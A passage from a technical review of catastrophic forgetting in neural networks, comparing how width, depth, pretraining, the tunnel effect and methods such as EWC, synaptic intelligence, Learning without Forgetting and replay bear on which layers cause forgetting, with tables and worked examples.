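Schliserman and colleagues guarantee recovery when the network starts close enough to a solution for all tasks and the tasks repeat. The guaranteed speed depends on the square of $r/G$, where $r$ is the number of layers and $G$ measures how sharply the output can respond to the weights. $G$ typically grows exponentially with depth. If it doubles with each layer, $r/G$ falls from 2/4 with two layers to 4/16 with four, and the guarantee requires four times as many repetitions for the same improvement, other things being equal. They suggest this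 might explain why deeper networks have been observed to forget more. The explanation is weak because a slower guarantee doesn't mean that training is slower, and because the result concerns recovery over many repetitions, whereas the experiments on split CIFAR-10 measured the damage after a single pass through the tasks.

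## How width, depth and pretraining change the picture

Researchers can also train networks of different widths and depths, with or without pretraining, on the same tasks and compare how much each forgets, without intervening on individual layers. Theory predicts that very wide networks forget little because their hidden weights barely move. Its predictions for depth conflict. Experiments on width also conflict, probably in large part because of differences in training length.

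### Width

In their 2020 preprint, Ramasesh and colleagues trained versions of the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet with different numbers of channels on split CIFAR-10. Each network trained for 30 epochs per task, long enough to classify every training image correctly. Wider networks were more accurate on both tasks, but the percentage drop in task 1 accuracy hardly changed over a roughly tenfold range in the number of weights.

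Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, reached the opposite conclusion. They split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes and trained a ten-layer ResNet on each task in turn for five epochs. The width factor multiplies the number of channels in every layer. The other figures are percentages averaged over tasks.

| Width factor | Accuracy right after each task | Forgetting | Final accuracy |
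|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.1 | 37.3 | 47.1 |
| 2 | 82.9 | 34.9 | 49.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 53.8 |
| 8 | 87.5 | 29.4 | 59.7 |

The wider networks learned new tasks better as well as forgetting less, so they did not keep old knowledge by refusing to change.

Part of the disagreement may come from the range of widths tested. In a convolutional network, ten times as many weights means only about three times the width. In the table, quadrupling the width from 1 to 4 cuts forgetting by 3.5 points, which would be easy to miss when the standard deviations are 2 to 3 points. The effect is also easier to see in longer sequences. The widest network led the narrowest by about 4 points on the first task when both had just learned it, and by more than 12 points after all 20 tasks.

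Training length differs even more. Each task had 2,500 images and five epochs in one study, and 25,000 images and 30 epochs in the preprint, so the preprint's networks processed 60 times as many images per task. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) tested whether wide networks still forget less when they train to high accuracy. Forgetting rose because the networks reached a higher peak accuracy on each task, which left more room for it to fall. Their weights also kept changing substantially, even at widths beyond those used in practice.

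Graldi and colleagues explain why width sometimes helps and sometimes doesn't. Suppose a network multiplies each of its $N$ hidden activations by a fixed readout weight of 1 or −1, adds the results and divides the sum by $\sqrt N$. Raising the output by 1 requires each activation to move by only $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.125 with 64 neurons and about 0.016 with 4,096, so widening this network makes its training lazier. If the network divides the sum by $N$ instead, each activation has to move by 1 at any width.

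They trained ResNets of different widths on split CIFAR-10 under both kinds of scaling. Wider networks forgot less under the first, which matches the usual default, but extra width did not reduce forgetting under the second. They also revisited the experiment with longer training, and found that long training and fairly large learning rates moved the network further from lazy behaviour. Width would therefore help with five epochs per task, but training until the network classifies every image correctly would remove most of the benefit. This is probably the main reason the two width studies disagree, although they also used different architectures and numbers of tasks.

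*On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (2024) found that the benefit of width levels off in fully connected networks with hidden layers wider than earlier studies had tried.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also widened one layer at a time, which tests the roles of early and late layers more directly. Their three-layer fully connected network learned to recognize handwritten digits in five successive tasks, each rotating the digits 22.5 degrees further than the last.

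| Neurons in layers 1, 2 and 3 | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|
| 64, 64, 64 | 37.2 |
| 64, 64, 1,024 | 37.2 |
| 64, 1,024, 64 | 36.9 |
| 1,024, 64, 64 | 29.8 |
| 1,024, 1,024, 1,024 | 27.8 |

Widening the first layer alone gave most of the benefit, and widening either of the others alone gave almost none. One reason may be that the first layer takes all 784 pixels as input, so widening it adds far more weights. The tasks may also matter, because rotation changes the images but not the classes, and Zhao and colleagues found that the classifier's weights change relatively less in that kind of sequence. Widening a later layer might help more when the classes change.

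### Depth

Adding layers did not reduce forgetting the way adding width did. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared networks with similar numbers of weights on the 20 CIFAR-100 tasks. Forgetting was 33.8 points in a ten-layer network with 1.7 million weights and 37.1 points in a narrower 28-layer network with 1.6 million. At about 3.5 million weights, it was 29.4 points with ten layers and 36.2 with 28.

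Mirzadeh and colleagues compare a linear model with a two-layer linear network and prove that an extra layer can cause forgetting even if it lets the network compute nothing new. For example, suppose the task 1 image is (1, 0) and the task 2 image is (0, 1). A linear model has one weight per input, so training on the second image changes only the second weight and the model never forgets. A two-layer network with a single hidden neuron multiplies the inputs by $u_1$ and $u_2$, adds the products, and multiplies the sum by $v$. All three weights start at 1, so the output for the task 1 image is 1, which is correct.

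If task 2 requires an output of 0.25, gradient descent with small steps lowers $u_2$ and $v$ together to 0.5. The weight $u_1$ receives no gradient because its input is zero, so the hidden neuron responds to the task 1 image as before. The output for that image is now $v u_1 = 0.5$, half of what it should be, and all the damage comes from the late weight $v$. A wider network would reduce this damage, because with many hidden neurons and random weights, the two images produce nearly perpendicular activations, and the late weights can adapt to one with little effect on the other.

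For deeper networks, Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute forgetting to the early layers instead. The gradient that reaches the first layer is a product of terms from all the later ones, so it can grow with depth. While learning the fifth rotation, an eight-layer network had a first-layer gradient almost three times as large as a two-layer network's. They measured this in plain fully connected networks and acknowledge that many standard techniques can prevent such growth. This result is weaker evidence about ResNets, whose shortcuts help keep gradients stable.

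### The tunnel effect

Some deep networks have late layers that add almost nothing to accuracy. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a single task and fitted a linear probe at every layer. In a 19-layer VGG on CIFAR-10, the probe at layer 7 reached 98 percent of the network's final accuracy. The later layers compressed the activations into about as many dimensions as there were classes. The researchers call the layers up to layer 7 the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

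A 34-layer ResNet had a shorter tunnel, starting at layer 20 on CIFAR-10 and layer 29 on CIFAR-100. Making fully connected networks deeper lengthened the tunnel but not the extractor. Training on fewer classes also lengthened the tunnel. The tunnel's weights change less than the extractor's during training, but resetting them to their starting values badly hurt the network's performance.

To find out which part forgets, Masarczyk and colleagues trained the VGG on two five-class CIFAR-10 tasks with separate heads. They saved both parts after each task, then tested every combination. The table gives accuracy in percent.

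| Extractor from | Tunnel from | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Task 1 | 92.04 | 56.8 |
| Task 1 | Task 2 | 92.5 | 58.04 |
| Task 2 | Task 2 | 50.84 | 93.94 |
| Task 2 | Task 1 | 50.66 | 93.72 |

Swapping the tunnels changed accuracy by little more than a point at most, while swapping the extractors changed it by 36 to 42 points. The last row combines new early layers with old late ones, as in the reset experiments. Restoring the late layers did not recover any accuracy here, so the early layers were responsible for the forgetting and the late layers were interchangeable between tasks.

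The tunnel discards information about the old classes that the extractor still supplies, even though changes to the tunnel's weights did not cause the forgetting. A new head trained on the new extractor and old tunnel scored only 56.1 percent on task 1, while a linear probe attached directly to the new extractor scored 74.4 percent. The extractor has also lost some of this information, since 74.4 percent is about 18 points below the original accuracy.

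Tunnels from different tasks are interchangeable only under some conditions. When task 1 had more classes than task 2, the tunnel from task 2 worked poorly on task 1, while the tunnel from task 1 worked on both. Compression explains this, because separating seven classes can take up to six directions, and a tunnel narrowed to suit three classes may not have that many.

Masarczyk and colleagues attribute the disagreement between their results and the earlier reset experiments to network size. The VGG that Ramasesh and colleagues used has ten convolutional layers and a quarter of the standard number of channels, which leaves little room for a tunnel. Davari and colleagues' probes on the small VGG support this explanation, since their accuracy was still rising at the last stage. Masarczyk and colleagues repeated the layer exchange on 13- and 19-layer VGGs at a quarter, one and two times the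 standard width, and concluded that which layers cause forgetting depends on several factors.

Depth may matter more than width, because cutting the 19-layer VGG to a quarter of its width only moved the start of the tunnel from layer 7 to layer 8. Those layers are in the next-to-last stage of the small VGG but in the first half of the large one. The layers that finish building the features could therefore cause forgetting in both networks, but count as "late" in the small one and "early" in the large one. Neither study tested this. Learning rates may also have contributed, since Masarczyk and colleagues list 0.1 for their VGGs and the rate in the preprint was 0.01.

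If the tunnel adds little accuracy, removing it should reduce accuracy only slightly. Masarczyk and colleagues trained versions of the 19-layer VGG with fewer convolutional layers on the same two tasks. The shorter networks performed about as well and forgot significantly less, until they were shorter than the original extractor.

### Starting from a pretrained network

All these networks started from random weights, so their early layers had to learn basic features from the first task. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, started with ResNets and vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. They trained these networks on the two split CIFAR-10 tasks used in the 2020 preprint.

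A transformer with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5 percent accuracy on task 1, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. On ten tasks of split CIFAR-100, the larger transformer lost 1.8 percent per task on average and 2.9 percent at most. Pretrained ResNets also forgot less as they grew. The ResNet in the 2020 preprint started from random weights and lost 17.9 points on split CIFAR-10.

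Size alone did not produce this resistance, because ResNets that started from random weights did not clearly forget less as they grew, which agrees with the preprint. Pretrained networks are also more accurate, so the researchers shortened the task 1 training of these networks until they were only as accurate on that task as the others. The pretrained networks still forgot less. The researchers plotted task 1 accuracy against task 2 accuracy at many points during training, with several learning rates, so that a network could not appear to resist forgetting simply by learning little of task 2.

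The pretrained networks needed at most 500 training steps per task, compared with 15,000 for those that started from random weights. This may be part of the reason they forget less, since a network that already has useful features has less to change. The heads may also have helped, because on split CIFAR-10 their weights started at zero and sent no gradient into the backbone at the first step, whereas random weights would have. This can't explain the advantage over networks that used the same kind of head, but it complicates comparisons with older studies.

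Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer suggest that pretrained networks forget less because they represent different classes more separately. After task 1, they measured trace overlap in the features just before the head. The average overlap between classes from different tasks was 0.907 in a 101-layer ResNet that started from random weights and 0.466 in a pretrained one. Larger pretrained networks also had less overlap. Less overlap limits forgetting in the frozen-feature model, but the evidence from these networks is only a correlation.

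Pretraining on photographs may also help less when the new images look different. The researchers fitted a power law relating the transformers' size to their average error on two tasks. Under this fit, doubling the number of weights halves the error on flower photographs but cuts it by only about a fifth on house numbers. The ResNets showed no such contrast. The error also includes failures to learn as well as forgetting.

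### Which layers change in pretrained transformers

A vision transformer is a series of blocks, each with an attention step that lets every patch of the image draw information from the others. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained 12-block transformers from CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, on new image collections and measured how broadly each block spread its attention across the image. The last six blocks accounted for a median of 93 percent of the change in this spread. When every weight could train at a high learning rate, the spread in the first four blocks stayed within 1.8 percent of its pretrained values, while in the last block it changed by 18.5 percent on photographs of pets.

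In the version with larger patches, the late blocks spread their attention more widely in seven of eight setups with satellite images but in none of eight with pets. The researchers suggest this is because land use shows up as texture across a whole satellite image, whereas identifying a breed depends on one animal. Their title links changes in attention to adaptation, and changes in the features to lost performance elsewhere. The attention measurements therefore show which blocks adapted, but those blocks may not have caused the forgetting.

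CKA results are less uniform. In *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AstroVink* (2026), a pretrained transformer learned to find gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them, in telescope images. Blocks 10 to 12 changed most and blocks 3 to 9 stayed fairly stable, but blocks 1 and 2 also changed substantially. The first blocks may have had to adjust because telescope images look unlike ordinary photographs. That would fit Zhao and colleagues' proposal that weights change most near the input or the output, depending on which one the new task changes.

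Changing the input doesn't always have this effect. *FaceMoE* (2026) adapted a face-recognition network from high-resolution to low-resolution images. CKA was 0.998 in the first block and 0.977 at the start of the last stage, then fell to 0.809 in the next block. But the method is designed to limit drift, so ordinary training might have changed the early blocks more.

High CKA in early layers can also be misleading in transformers. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) compared models before and after researchers tried to remove the influence of some training images. As is usual, early layers stayed highly similar and later blocks changed more. The same pattern appeared in comparisons with a model retrained without those images, so early layers can be similar without having preserved anything in particular.

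In these measurements, late blocks usually change most even when the early ones start out good, though the telescope images are a partial exception. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* found most of the damage to features in the last layer of a small transformer without pretraining, so the pattern does not depend on good early layers. But the four studies of larger transformers and face recognition measured change, and none of these layer-by-layer results shows how much each block's change reduced accuracy on old tasks. For convolutional networks trained from scratch on CIFAR, resetting or exchanging layers does show this, and the results point to the late stages of a small VGG and the early layers of a large one.

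Repeating these resets on a pretrained transformer would need a harder sequence than split CIFAR-10. The largest model lost less than half a percent there, so restoring any group of blocks could recover almost nothing. Telescope or medical images might cause enough forgetting to measure, and would also test whether the first blocks contribute to it when the input changes.

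## What weight penalties and replay do to each layer

Methods that prevent forgetting also give evidence about where it happens. If holding one part of the network steady protects the old task and holding another part steady does not, the first part probably matters more. The evidence is indirect because most methods act on every layer at once.

### Penalties on individual weights

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the loss on task 2:

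$$L(\theta)=L_2(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{1,i})^2 .$$

Here $L_2$ is the task 2 loss, $\theta_{1,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of task 1, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect task 1. The importance $F_i$ is the average, over task 1 images, of the squared gradient of the log-probability the network gives the correct class. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights. With $\lambda=1$, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the loss if its importance is 4, and 0.00005 if its importance is 0.01.

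The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The probability of a set of weights given the data from both tasks is proportional to how well those weights explain task 2, times their probability given task 1 alone. The second factor is too complicated to compute, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve centred on the task 1 weights, whose negative logarithm gives a quadratic penalty. Near a minimum, $F_i$ approximates the second derivative of the task 1 loss. The EWC penalty is therefore the second-order estimate of forgetting, $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H_1\Delta$, without the terms that link different weights.

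"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the new task. With EWC, the network learned the new task and forgot less of the earlier ones.

They also compared the importance values from pairs of tasks, layer by layer, to see whether the tasks relied on the same weights. When the shuffling affected only an 8 by 8 square in the middle of the image, the important weights overlapped at every depth. When it affected nearly the whole image, they overlapped much less in the early layers but still overlapped near the output. The network apparently used separate early weights for each task and shared the late ones, whereas on split CIFAR-10 the tasks conflict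 mostly in the late layers. Shuffling pixels changes the input but not the classes, so this result fits Zhao and colleagues' proposal that weights change most near the end of the network, input or output, that the new task alters.

Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses the same quadratic penalty but measures importance during training. At each step of task 1, it multiplies the change in a weight by the gradient, which estimates how much that change lowered the loss. It then divides the total, $\omega_i$, by the square of the distance the weight moved:

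$$C_i=\frac{\omega_i}{(\theta_{1,i}-\theta_{0,i})^2},$$

where $\theta_{0,i}$ is the weight's starting value. Suppose a weight moved from 0.2 to 0.7 during task 1 and lowered the loss by 0.1 along the way. Its importance is 0.1/0.25, or 0.4. With $\lambda=2$, moving it another 0.5 during task 2 adds a penalty of 0.1, exactly the loss it had removed.

EWC can assign too little importance to final-layer weights when a network has been trained until it fits every image. In that layer, the importance of a class's weights contains the factor $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of that class and $y$ is 1 if it is the correct class and 0 otherwise. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, point out that this factor nearly vanishes when the network is confident and right. For the correct class, the factor is 0.0001 at a probability of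 0.99 and 0.16 at a probability of 0.6, so one uncertain image counts as much as 1,600 confident ones with similar activations. Raising $\lambda$ can make up for importance values that are uniformly too small, but it can't correct this imbalance between images.

Liu and Chang demonstrate the problem only in the final layer. The same error $p-y$ scales the gradient that reaches every earlier layer, so the problem should affect the whole network, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to make EWC favour early layers over late ones. To correct it, they reverse the sign of the class scores, only while calculating importance, so that a confident correct answer produces a large error. They report that this version clearly outperforms standard EWC and SI when the network must choose among all the classes seen so far.

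### Preserving outputs instead of weights

In *Learning without Forgetting* (LwF), Li and Hoiem (2016) run the new task's images through the old network before training and record the probabilities it gives to the old classes. They add outputs for the new classes, train only those outputs, and then train the whole network to classify the new images while reproducing the recorded probabilities. LwF needs no old images and puts no penalty on the weights.

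The loss for reproducing the old outputs is

$$L_{\text{old}}=-\sum_i y_i'\log\hat y_i',\qquad y_i'=\frac{\sqrt{y_i}}{\sum_j\sqrt{y_j}},$$

where $y$ holds the recorded probabilities, $\hat y$ holds the current ones, and $\hat y'$ comes from $\hat y$ in the same way. The square roots give small probabilities more influence. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25.

Li and Hoiem used AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and an output layer. They started from networks pretrained on ImageNet or on Places365, a collection of about 1.6 million photographs of scenes, and added a much smaller task. One baseline froze the convolutional layers and trained only the fully connected ones, so it measures how much the network forgets when only those later layers change. The table gives percent accuracy on the old task.

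| Old task, then new task | Before the new task | Whole network trained | Convolutional layers frozen | LwF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then bird species | 57.0 | 50.9 | 54.9 | 54.7 |
| ImageNet, then indoor scenes | 57.1 | 53.9 | 56.5 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet, then handwritten digits | 57.1 | 47.0 | 56.8 | 49.8 |
| Places365, then bird species | 51.7 | 43.3 | 49.7 | 47.9 |

Freezing the convolutional layers prevented between two thirds and nearly all of the forgetting, even though the fully connected layers hold most of AlexNet's weights. Most of the forgetting in these pretrained networks therefore depended on changes in the first five layers. The effect was strongest for digits, which look least like photographs. The comparison does not show which of the five layers mattered, and no run trained the convolutional layers with the fully connected ones frozen. Freezing also lowered accuracy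 on the birds from 57.0 to 53.8 percent for the network that started from ImageNet.

Digits were also the hardest case for LwF. The old network's outputs on images of digits contain little information about how it classifies photographs, so preserving them protected the old task poorly.

Li and Hoiem also compared LwF with a uniform penalty on weight changes, like the one Kirkpatrick and colleagues rejected. The penalty's results fell between those of freezing the shared layers and training them freely, and LwF outperformed it. Li and Hoiem suggest that penalizing each weight separately doesn't prevent many small changes from adding up to a large change in the output.

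Training the new outputs first, which also reduced forgetting on split CIFAR-10, helped ordinary training much more than it helped LwF. After the network learned the birds, ImageNet accuracy under ordinary training was 50.9 percent with this step and 42.5 percent without it. Under LwF, it was 54.7 percent with the step and 53.5 percent without it.

### Extra layers for each task

Giving each task its own late layers sharply reduced forgetting on split CIFAR-10, but Li and Hoiem had found no advantage in a similar approach four years earlier. In addition to separate outputs, they gave each task its own copy of the last fully connected layer or of both fully connected layers. On ImageNet followed by birds, old-task accuracy was 54.7 percent with separate outputs only, 54.7 with one extra separate layer and 54.6 with two. Accuracy on the birds was 57.7, 56.2 and 57.1 percent, respectively. The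 differences were equally small for two other pairs of tasks.

The two experiments started from different amounts of forgetting. LwF was already protecting the old task, so only 2.3 points remained to recover on ImageNet, while the unprotected networks on split CIFAR-10 had lost between 18 and 39 points. A separate copy also gives less protection under LwF. LwF keeps training the old task's layers to reproduce the recorded outputs, so they can still drift. When Ramasesh and colleagues gave each task its own late stages, training on task 2 left the task 1 stages unchanged.

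What the layers contain matters too. Ramasesh and colleagues separated the last two stages of the small VGG, which are convolutional and hold most of its convolutional weights. In AlexNet, the separate layers were fully connected, and the freezing comparison suggests that they caused only a minor part of the forgetting. Extra task-specific layers seem to help when they replace shared layers that cause the forgetting. The 2016 result therefore doesn't contradict the later one, and it is weak evidence about networks trained from scratch.

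### Sharing or separating late features

Ramasesh and colleagues compared how EWC, SI and replay affected the activations of task 1 images. In basic replay, the network trains on a mix of new images and stored images from old tasks, all with their correct labels. All three methods kept late activations closer to their original values, and even a little protection raised the CKA score of the late stages considerably. This held for the three architectures and both CIFAR datasets.

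Networks with similar CKA scores can represent the two tasks differently. A network might use the same late features for both tasks, or keep the tasks in separate directions that do not interfere with each other. Ramasesh and colleagues distinguished these cases by measuring how much the main directions of task 1 and task 2 activations overlapped after training on both tasks.

With EWC and SI, the overlap between the two tasks stayed high even in the last stages, and in some cases rose. With replay, it fell in the last stages as the amount of replay increased. All three methods raised the overlap in the early and middle stages. Replay had a similar effect on the celebrity photographs, where the tasks share the same outputs.

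A plausible explanation is that a weight penalty keeps the late filters close to their task 1 values, so images from both tasks produce activations along the same directions, and the new head learns to classify from those activations. Replay only requires the network to keep classifying the stored images correctly, so the weights are free to change, and the network can satisfy both tasks by moving their features apart. Under the frozen-feature model, less overlap between the tasks' features also means less interference for replay to correct.

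Replay makes the tasks' subspaces more nearly orthogonal, but Ramasesh and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the subspaces as orthogonal. Orthogonal subspaces would have an overlap of 0, whereas the late-stage overlap stays above roughly 0.7 in the plots that vary the amount of replay. These plots show similarity rather than accuracy, so they can't show whether sharing or separating features protects the old task better.

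Whether replay or uniform EWC is more accurate seems to depend on the network. Moser and colleagues compared them on ten tasks of split CIFAR-100. On an 18-layer ResNet, replay with 500 stored images scored 65.8 percent and EWC scored 55.5. On a six-layer network trained from scratch, replay scored 44.1 percent and EWC scored 57.2.

Stabilizing the late layers can prevent forgetting, but it isn't necessary. Ramasesh and colleagues built a weight-orthogonalization case in which the two tasks' features are perpendicular. The final layer moved steadily away from its task 1 weights over 50 epochs, with no forgetting. A final layer trained on ordinary features also moved steadily away, but it forgot task 1. The distance that late weights move therefore isn't enough to tell whether a network has forgotten.

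### Why the same penalty may not suit every layer

EWC can penalize a change to the final layer that leaves old scores intact as much as one that alters them. Suppose the layer has two weights and every task 1 image has the features (1, 1), so its score is the sum of the weights. Raising one weight by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves every old score unchanged, while raising both by 0.1 changes every old score by 0.2. EWC adds the same penalty in both cases because it squares each weight's change separately.

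Moser and colleagues argue that the harm from changing a layer's weights, per unit of movement, depends on the largest eigenvalue of the layer's Hessian, which is the curvature in its sharpest direction. EWC uses only the diagonal entries, which do not determine the largest eigenvalue.

Suppose two layers have $d$ weights each, and one has the identity matrix as its Hessian while the other has a matrix of all 1s. EWC gives both layers the same penalty because the two matrices have the same diagonal. But the largest eigenvalue is 1 for the identity matrix and $d$ for the all-ones matrix, since multiplying the all-ones matrix by a column of 1s gives a column of $d$s.

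Suppose $d=100$ and each weight in a layer rises by 0.1, a total movement of length 1. The second-order estimate of forgetting is 0.5 for the identity layer and 50 for the all-ones layer, but the EWC penalty (with $\lambda=1$) is 0.5 for both. Moser and colleagues prove that the largest eigenvalue of such a matrix is always between 1 and $d$ times the average of its diagonal, so this example is the extreme case.

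They propose multiplying each layer's penalty by a strength proportional to the largest eigenvalue of that layer's Hessian. Curvature was highest in the early layers of most of the pretrained networks they measured, so they recommend protecting early layers strongly and letting late layers change. They acknowledge that this correction is crude, because a single strength per layer can't match the true increase in loss in every direction unless the Hessian is a multiple of the identity. In the all-ones layer, a strength of 100 would be right for weight changes that all point the same way, but it would also penalize harmless changes that cancel out.

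A layer with a large top eigenvalue can also do little harm in practice, because its weights may move mostly in other directions during training. Moser and colleagues measured the weight changes during the second task of split CIFAR-100 and used them to estimate the damage. An estimate that assumes each layer's weights move entirely in its sharpest direction was about 780 times larger than the full second-order estimate for an 18-layer ResNet, and about 950 times larger for a 50-layer one.

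Their theory also predicts that, for the same amount of forgetting, a uniform penalty leaves the network worse at the new task, by an amount that grows with the ratio of the highest to the lowest layer sensitivity. The proof, however, first shows that the uniform penalty strength that gives the same forgetting must be greater than the lowest layer sensitivity, then assumes that it is no greater to obtain the bound. The general idea is reasonable, but the proof doesn't establish how much worse the network would be.

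### Testing the early-layer recipe

Moser and colleagues tested two kinds of schedule for the penalty strength on split CIFAR-100. One divided the strength by a constant factor $\alpha$ at each successive layer, and the other made it proportional to the curvature measured in a network pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives each schedule's average accuracy in percent at its best overall strength, over three seeds.

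| Network | Same strength everywhere | Strength falls with depth | Strength follows measured curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network, from scratch | 57.2 | 59.8 | – |
| 18-layer ResNet | 55.5 | 54.2 | 51.0 |
| 50-layer ResNet | 45.3 | 43.1 | 33.0 |

The recipe helped only on the small network, and following the measured curvature exactly did worse than a uniform penalty on both ResNets. Moser and colleagues attribute this to noise in the measurements and to the extreme ratios between layers, which tightly constrain one early stage and leave the rest with too little freedom. Using the square root of the ratios raised the 18-layer ResNet to 59.0 percent, compared with 55.7 for the uniform penalty in that experiment. Measuring the curvature again after each task and applying the same smoothing halved forgetting. Neither change clearly beat a uniform penalty on the 50-layer ResNet.

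The gain on the small network came from learning new tasks better, even though the network forgot more. Weaker protection of the late layers raised forgetting from about 0.005, when the strength grew fourfold per layer ($\alpha=1/4$), to about 0.16, when it shrank eightfold per layer ($\alpha=8$). It also helped the network learn new tasks, and average accuracy depends on both retention and new learning. Moser and colleagues conclude that the late layers are the sensitive ones in this network, the opposite of the pattern in pretrained networks.

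That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because changing $\alpha$ alters the total penalty strength as well as its distribution across layers. With a first-layer strength of 200, the sixth layer has a strength of 204,800 at $\alpha=1/4$ and 0.006 at $\alpha=8$. Less forgetting at $\alpha=1/4$ could be due to a much stronger penalty overall.

Their other main test used a pretrained vision transformer and varied learning rates instead of penalties. In SLCA, an existing method, the backbone's learning rate is a tenth of the head's. Moser and colleagues reduced the backbone's rates further towards the input, so that the earliest layer learned at about a tenth of its usual SLCA rate. For a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, final accuracy rose from 91.35 to 91.80 percent over five task orders, and forgetting fell from 5.83 to 4.37 points. For the same architecture pretrained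 without labels using MoCoV3, the best schedule did not improve accuracy, which was 84.26 percent against 84.44 percent with standard SLCA.

They present the contrast as support for their theory, but the curvature measurements are evidence against it. Protecting the early layers helped the ImageNet-21k transformer, whose curvature was highest in the eleventh of its twelve blocks, but not the MoCoV3 transformer, whose curvature was highest at the input. Slower learning in the early layers may be useful for some other reason, such as preserving general features that every task needs.

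Which layers have the highest curvature also depends on training. At random initialization, a 50-layer ResNet's curvature rose from about 300 at the input to about 127,000 in the head. In a similar network trained from scratch with EWC on split CIFAR-100, the last convolutional stage was the most sensitive after the first task and remained so through all ten. Its final sensitivity was 3,201, compared with 126 for the head. The advice to protect early layers therefore applies to certain pretrained networks, but a network trained from scratch may need stronger protection near the end of its backbone.

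### Stabilizing only the last hidden layer

Kazanskii (2026), in *Geometry of Forgetting*, reached a recipe that looks like the opposite. The method, FlowLess-R, works together with replay. When it stores an image, it also stores the activations that the image produces at that moment. During later tasks, it adds a penalty for moving away from them:

$$L=L_{\text{replay}}+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert z_i-\tilde z_i\rVert^2,$$

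where $\tilde z_i$ is the stored activation vector of image $i$, $z_i$ is its current one, and $N$ is the number of replayed images in the batch.

Kazanskii tested which layer to stabilize, using handwritten digits split into five two-class tasks, one head for all ten digits, and 40 stored images per task. The network had three hidden layers of 256, 256 and 64 neurons. Each result is an average over four penalty strengths and ten seeds.

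| Activations stabilized | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (replay only) | 72.98 | 32.69 |
| First hidden layer | 72.77 | 32.85 |
| Second hidden layer | 73.10 | 32.49 |
| Last hidden layer | 78.30 | 25.90 |
| Second and last | 77.32 | 27.07 |
| All three | 75.76 | 28.97 |

Stabilizing the last hidden layer alone worked best, and stabilizing either of the others alone did almost nothing. Kazanskii suggests that the last hidden layer supports the classifier's decisions most directly, while earlier layers benefit from being free to adapt. That may explain why accuracy was lower when all three layers were stabilized, but it is less clear why forgetting also rose. The extra penalties may have competed with the replay loss, which trained the network to classify the same stored images correctly.

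The comparison also uses the same four penalty strengths for every layer and averages over them. The penalty sums squared differences over all the neurons in a layer, so the same strength can have quite a different effect on a layer of 256 neurons than on one of 64. The early layers might have done better with strengths tuned for them. Kazanskii ran the layer comparison only on digits and a small network.

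On split CIFAR-10, an 18-layer ResNet used the last-layer version throughout, and the best strength reduced forgetting from 27.75 to 19.34 points. The best accuracy at any strength was only 1.76 points above that of replay alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. The network therefore probably lost on new tasks most of what it gained on old ones.

### Whether the two recipes conflict

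Moser and colleagues penalize changes in weights, while Kazanskii penalizes changes in activations. The last hidden layer's activations depend on the weights of all three hidden layers, so a penalty on those activations sends a gradient back through all three. This penalty resists early changes that would alter the final features of the stored images but allows other early changes. A penalty on the first layer's activations doesn't constrain the two later layers, so changes there can still cause forgetting. That penalty's failure on the digits therefore isn't evidence that early weights are safe to change.

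Changing an early weight can also do damage that is hard to see until the late layers. Suppose the first layer outputs 1 for an old image, and the second layer multiplies its input by 10 and subtracts 9, so it also outputs 1. If training on a new task raises the first output to 1.1, the second output becomes 2, even though the second layer's weights have not changed. The activation changes by 10 percent in the early layer and by 100 percent in the late one. Strongly protecting the early weight or penalizing changes to the late activation would have prevented this.

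The example shows that the recipes can be compatible, but it doesn't show that early weights caused the forgetting in any particular network. On split CIFAR-10, the resets suggest that changes in the late weights themselves caused it. In AlexNet, freezing the convolutional layers prevented most of the forgetting, which suggests that changes in earlier weights were responsible. The recipes conflict only if both are applied to weights in the same kind of network. The evidence favours protecting late weights in small networks trained from scratch and early weights in at least some pretrained networks.

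Kazanskii's experiment could help settle whether the last-layer penalty worked in the digit network mainly by restraining the late weights or by preventing small, harmful changes in the early ones. This would involve measuring how far each layer's weights moved with and without the penalty, and then resetting one layer at a time.

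## Replay, the final classifier and cheap repair

Replay can keep the features of old and new tasks apart, but training the final classifier to use those features correctly takes far more stored images. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, measured the two requirements separately. They trained an 18-layer ResNet from scratch on ten tasks of CIFAR-100, and another on ten tasks of Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. They also used two networks pretrained on ImageNet, training a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and a 50-layer ResNet on 200 species of birds.

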